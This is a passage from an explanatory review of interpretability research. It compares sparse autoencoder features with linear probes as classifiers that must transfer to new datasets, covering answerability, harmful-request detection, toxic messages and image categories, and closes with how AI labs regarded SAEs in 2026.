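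Macro-averaged F1 is a fairer measure because it gives both groups equal weight. Averaged over all 24 transfers in the two models, it is about 67 for the classifier and 71 for the directions with their original thresholds. With new thresholds, the directions reach about 80, only 2.6 points below directions computed on the test dataset. Most of the directions' advantage on new datasets therefore comes from the new thresholds, and Lavi and colleagues did not reset the classifier's threshold. On MuSiQue, the directions did better than the classifier only with new thresholds.

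The directions did worse on other kinds of question. On CREPE, a collection of questions with false premises from online forums, F1 was only 59 to 62 even with new thresholds, compared with 50 for guessing on an evenly split dataset. On SelfAware, F1 was 71 to 79, but differences in vocabulary between the two groups may have helped. The CREPE result suggests that a shifted threshold is not the only obstacle and that false premises may involve a partly different signal.

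Lavi and colleagues did not test SAE features, so we don't know whether new thresholds would help those features transfer. Their prompt may also have made transfer easier. It gave the model the same word to output for every unanswerable question, and they chose the direction for its effect on that word. The direction could therefore represent whether the model will output "unanswerable" as much as whether the answer is missing. Heindrich and colleagues only told the model to answer the question.

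### New combinations of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that both linear probes and SAEs will fail when known concepts occur together in new combinations, even if the model represents each concept by a fixed direction. They start from superposition, where a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The concepts' directions can't all be at right angles, so a probe for one concept also picks up others.

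Suppose that "unanswerable" adds 1 to a probe's score, that "algebra" subtracts 0.8, and that the threshold is 0.5. If the training questions contain no algebra, training can't correct the subtraction. An unanswerable algebra question then scores 0.2, and the probe classifies it as answerable. If every question in the new dataset is about algebra, all the scores drop by 0.8 and a lower threshold solves the problem. But if the interfering concepts vary from question to question, unanswerable questions can score below answerable ones, and then no threshold separates the two groups.

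As a remedy, Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose sparse coding. Where an SAE applies a fixed encoder, sparse coding searches, separately for each activation $y$, for the few features $h$ that best rebuild it from a set of directions $W$:

$$\min_h \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

In simulations with known concepts, this search reached about 97% accuracy on unseen combinations when it had the true directions. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the search while keeping the SAE's own directions hardly helped, so the directions were the main problem. With directions learned by an older method, sparse coding beat linear probes 92% to 83% when there were at most a few hundred concepts. With thousands of concepts, it could no longer learn good directions and did worse than the probes.

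The simulations match the answerability study better for linear probes than for SAEs, because the simulated SAEs trained on data that lacked the test combinations, whereas the Gemma SAEs trained on billions of tokens of varied text. On activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, sparse coding averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for an SAE. Those tests drew their training and test examples from the same datasets, so they don't show whether sparse coding improves transfer in a real language model.

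## What does the study add to the evidence on whether SAEs are useful?

People who call SAEs useful may mean that SAE features make good classifiers, that they help researchers discover things nobody was looking for, or that they are the concepts a model uses. These claims are largely independent. A feature could be poor at detecting harmful requests and still help someone find a flaw in a dataset. Heindrich and colleagues tested features as classifiers, and most of the comparable evidence is also about classification.

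### SAE features against linear probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks with two possible labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token, mostly at layer 20. They used five standard methods as baselines. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, did best most often. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two groups of training examples.

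To imitate choosing a method before seeing the test data, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest AUC on validation examples for each task, then measured its AUC on separate test examples. They did this once with SAE classifiers among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce, when one label was much rarer than the other, or when some training labels were wrong.

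For eight tasks, the test data differed from the training data. The researchers changed the language of three tasks, and altered the names or substituted cartoon characters in three others about historical figures. The last two were existing, more extreme versions of a grammar task and a logic task. Overall, logistic regression transferred better than an SAE classifier.

The SAE classifiers may have transferred poorly because they relied on features for accidental cues. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top eight features for each of three tasks with poor transfer. One language model described the features, another ranked them by relevance to the task, and the researchers then removed the lowest-ranked features first. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUC on the new data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another.

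The paper is inconsistent about the third task, recognising politicians. In the main text, the researchers write that AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, but they conclude from this that the task needs all eight features. In the appendix, they list the task as one where pruning failed. AUC therefore most likely fell by 0.077. Even where pruning helped, it recovered only a small part of what the classifiers had lost on the new data, so accidental cues were probably not the main problem.

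A plausible description is an unreliable guide to whether a feature will transfer. One task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature, supposedly for laboratory equipment, did about as well as the first on the translations, although the language model had ranked it last for relevance.

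Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to the answerability study. They used the same chat model, also at layer 20, and tested a single concept, whether a user's request is harmful. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with added text meant to get around the model's safeguards (jailbreaks), and harmless requests that look harmful. The 3,850 out-of-domain prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts.

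The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in-domain and 0.999 out-of-domain. Single SAE features were much worse and couldn't fit the training data. SAE classifiers with about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new in-domain prompts, but they were distinctly worse out-of-domain. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, that sparse classifiers would lose less than linear probes in the transfer. Finetuning the SAEs on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so the lack of conversations in their original training text accounts for only part of the result.

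Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activations $x$. This lowered performance by about 0.002 on in-domain test prompts but by 0.048 on out-of-domain prompts, or 0.039 with a finetuned SAE. These probes had as many weights as ordinary ones, so the loss can't come from using too few features. It comes from information that the SAE discarded and that mattered mainly on out-of-domain prompts.

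### Why answerability gave a different result

The linear probe was the more dependable method in these two comparisons, but it was unreliable too in the answerability study, where some features beat it on the celebrity questions. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, because Heindrich and colleagues used 2,000 examples, which is between the 1,024 and 4,046 used in the two comparisons.

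Part of the explanation is that the features that beat the linear probe on the celebrity questions stood out only after testing, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues selected theirs using the training data. But this can't explain why the linear probe did badly on those questions.

Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy, while the other two teams measured AUC. Some of the linear probes' failures on answerability may therefore come from misplaced thresholds, like those Lavi and colleagues corrected.

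Linear probes can also generalize poorly when measured by AUC. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. This is related to answerability, since a model that lacks the necessary information will often answer wrongly. Their seven datasets covered short factual answers, yes/no questions and multiple choice. For Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the probes' average AUC was clearly lower on datasets they weren't trained on, especially when the type of task changed.

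Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of probe input, none of them SAE features. Raw activations were among the best inputs in-domain but lost much of their advantage in transfer. Some compressed inputs, such as the ten highest output probabilities, transferred better. More complex classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones. These results fit the idea that a classifier with less capacity learns fewer quirks of its training set, although a short list of probabilities compresses information very differently from an SAE.

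The size of the shift probably matters as well. The new prompts in the DeepMind test were still requests to a chatbot, and a translated sentence still either contains the phrase or doesn't. But a question about a passage lacks an answer for a different reason than a question about an equation does. The choice of concept may matter too. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests on any subject, which could give them one general signal for harm. They have less reason to treat a date missing from a passage and an undefined letter in an equation alike. The studies differ in both the size of the shift and the concept, so they can't show which matters more.

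Given the answerability results, harmful requests seem to be a favourable case for linear probes. From the other two comparisons alone, one might conclude that linear probes transfer well and SAE features don't.

### Results in favour of SAEs

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, got better results with a different kind of SAE classifier. They summed each feature's values over all tokens in a text, set sums above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained logistic regression on the full set of features. In a test on toxic messages in several languages, these classifiers reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for linear probes.

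Transfer between languages was weaker. Classifiers trained on English had an F1 15 to 20% lower on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. SAE features achieved the highest scores across the transfers but also varied the most, and Gallifant and colleagues call linear probes the more stable alternative. Similarly, in the answerability study some features did very well, but it was hard to predict which.

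The SAE classifiers also had more information in this comparison, because they used every token and the linear probes used only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters on a sample of their own datasets. SAE classifiers beat the baselines only 2.2% of the time when both used the last token. They won 19.6% of the time when they used each feature's highest value over all tokens, but only 8.7% when a baseline also used all tokens. Converting feature values to 0 or 1 made the SAE classifiers worse in this test, so the advantage on toxic messages may depend on the task.

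In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues predicted whether the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model would answer factual questions correctly. F1 was above 80% with the right passage in the prompt, but dropped by about 20% when they removed or swapped the passage. Features from the 2-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's success nearly as well as the larger model's own features. These features may therefore reflect how easy a question is in general more than which facts a particular model has learned.

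SAEs have also had some success with images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 categories, then tested the classifiers on four other collections with categories from ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the image model's original activations and then with SAE features.

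| Image model | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

In the study by Olson and colleagues, too, whether SAE features helped depended on the dataset. They conclude that the features improve out-of-domain generalization, which is true of five of the twelve comparisons, including three of the four for DINOv2, the most accurate model. But DINOv2 lost almost nine points on artworks, and the average over the four datasets fell for all three models. They also note that more tuning might have improved the baselines.

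### Finding things nobody was looking for

There is better evidence that SAEs are useful for exploration. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected this and other differences in formatting before training the final classifiers, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's success.

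Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar flaws. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a feature for punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. In CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar often disagreed with the labels and seemed to be right. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did.

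Linear probes could expose both flaws too. Many of the CoLA sentences that logistic regression appeared to misclassify were mislabelled. When the researchers ran the classifier for ChatGPT text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The practical advantage of SAEs is that descriptions of their features are often already online. An SAE can also separate cues that a linear probe combines into one score.

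A feature doesn't have to transfer to other datasets to be useful for inspecting data. The question-mark feature was valuable because it responded to a quirk of one dataset, though responding to such a quirk would be a serious fault in a classifier. The failures in the answerability study are therefore not evidence against this use of SAEs.

Transfer matters more for a use that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks proposed in reply to Smith and colleagues. Sometimes no labelled data can separate the signal researchers want from one they don't. If every doctor in the training data is a man, for instance, a classifier for doctors may learn to detect men. Marks and other researchers had developed a method called SHIFT, in which a person finds and removes the classifier's gender-related features. Marks acknowledged that deleting certain words also works well in their test case, so researchers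 have yet to show that SHIFT helps in a harder one. The features must also cover the unwanted concept fully. If they respond to gender only in some kinds of text, part of the bias will remain.

### The model's own concepts

Another reader objected that the DeepMind test was unfair to SAEs because it started from a human concept. Gemma might represent a concept that almost matches "harmful intent" but differs in some cases. A linear probe trained on human labels would learn the human concept, while an SAE feature for Gemma's concept would score lower despite describing the model more accurately. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

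The same objection applies to answerability. A feature that responds when a passage lacks the answer could be a real concept in Gemma and still fail on equations. Such a failure shows that "answerability" is too broad a name for the feature.

Even a direction that transfers well can carry information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's value and see what happens, as Ferrando and colleagues did with features for unknown names.

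Smith and colleagues think that current SAEs are far from capturing a model's true concepts and doubt whether a definitive set of them exists. But their classification results are only weak evidence for this because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give classifiers only a slight advantage. Paulo and Belrose provide more direct evidence. They found that SAEs with different random starting weights learn partly different features, and a definitive set shouldn't depend on the starting weights.

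### How laboratories regard SAEs in 2026

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would put less work into improving SAEs. They wrote that their own results alone would not have justified this, but other researchers had also found SAEs inadequate for steering models and for removing knowledge from them. They suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs, though they kept SAEs as a tool and expected them to help with puzzling model behaviour.

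In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for this kind of work, including debugging unexpected behaviour and auditing AI agents. Around the same time, Neel Nanda, who had contributed to the March report, described the team's new approach in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges its methods by measurable tasks that use today's models and stand in for important safety problems.

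Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, continues to research SAEs. In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson call SAEs "a valuable tool" and present a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

Gemma Scope 2 could do better than the older SAEs on answerability. Its training used a form of the Matryoshka method, which makes smaller groups of features reconstruct the activations on their own and so discourages narrow features from absorbing parts of general ones. The comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and Gallifant and colleagues all used earlier SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues did include Matryoshka SAEs when they compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs made slightly better classifiers under standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant.

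*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope 2 features, from every layer of Gemma 3 27B, still fit when the language, script or wording of a text changes. These changes are closer to the translated "living room" sentences than to the step from reading passages to algebra, so the test can't show whether Gemma Scope 2 has a general answerability feature.

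Standard benchmarks are of little help here. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used collection. One of them, which builds on SHIFT, scores how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, so it is the most relevant to transfer. Chanin advises against using this measure and one other. For two of four SAEs, its score at a standard setting got worse as training progressed. In a test on artificial activations with known features, better SAEs tended to score lower on it at some other settings.

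The most reliable measure uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. With classifiers that use one feature, repeated runs on the same SAE varied so little that a difference of 0.004 in accuracy between two SAEs is meaningful. Variants of the same design were still hard to tell apart. The measure also tests features on the same kind of data used to select them, so an SAE could score higher without having features that transfer any better.
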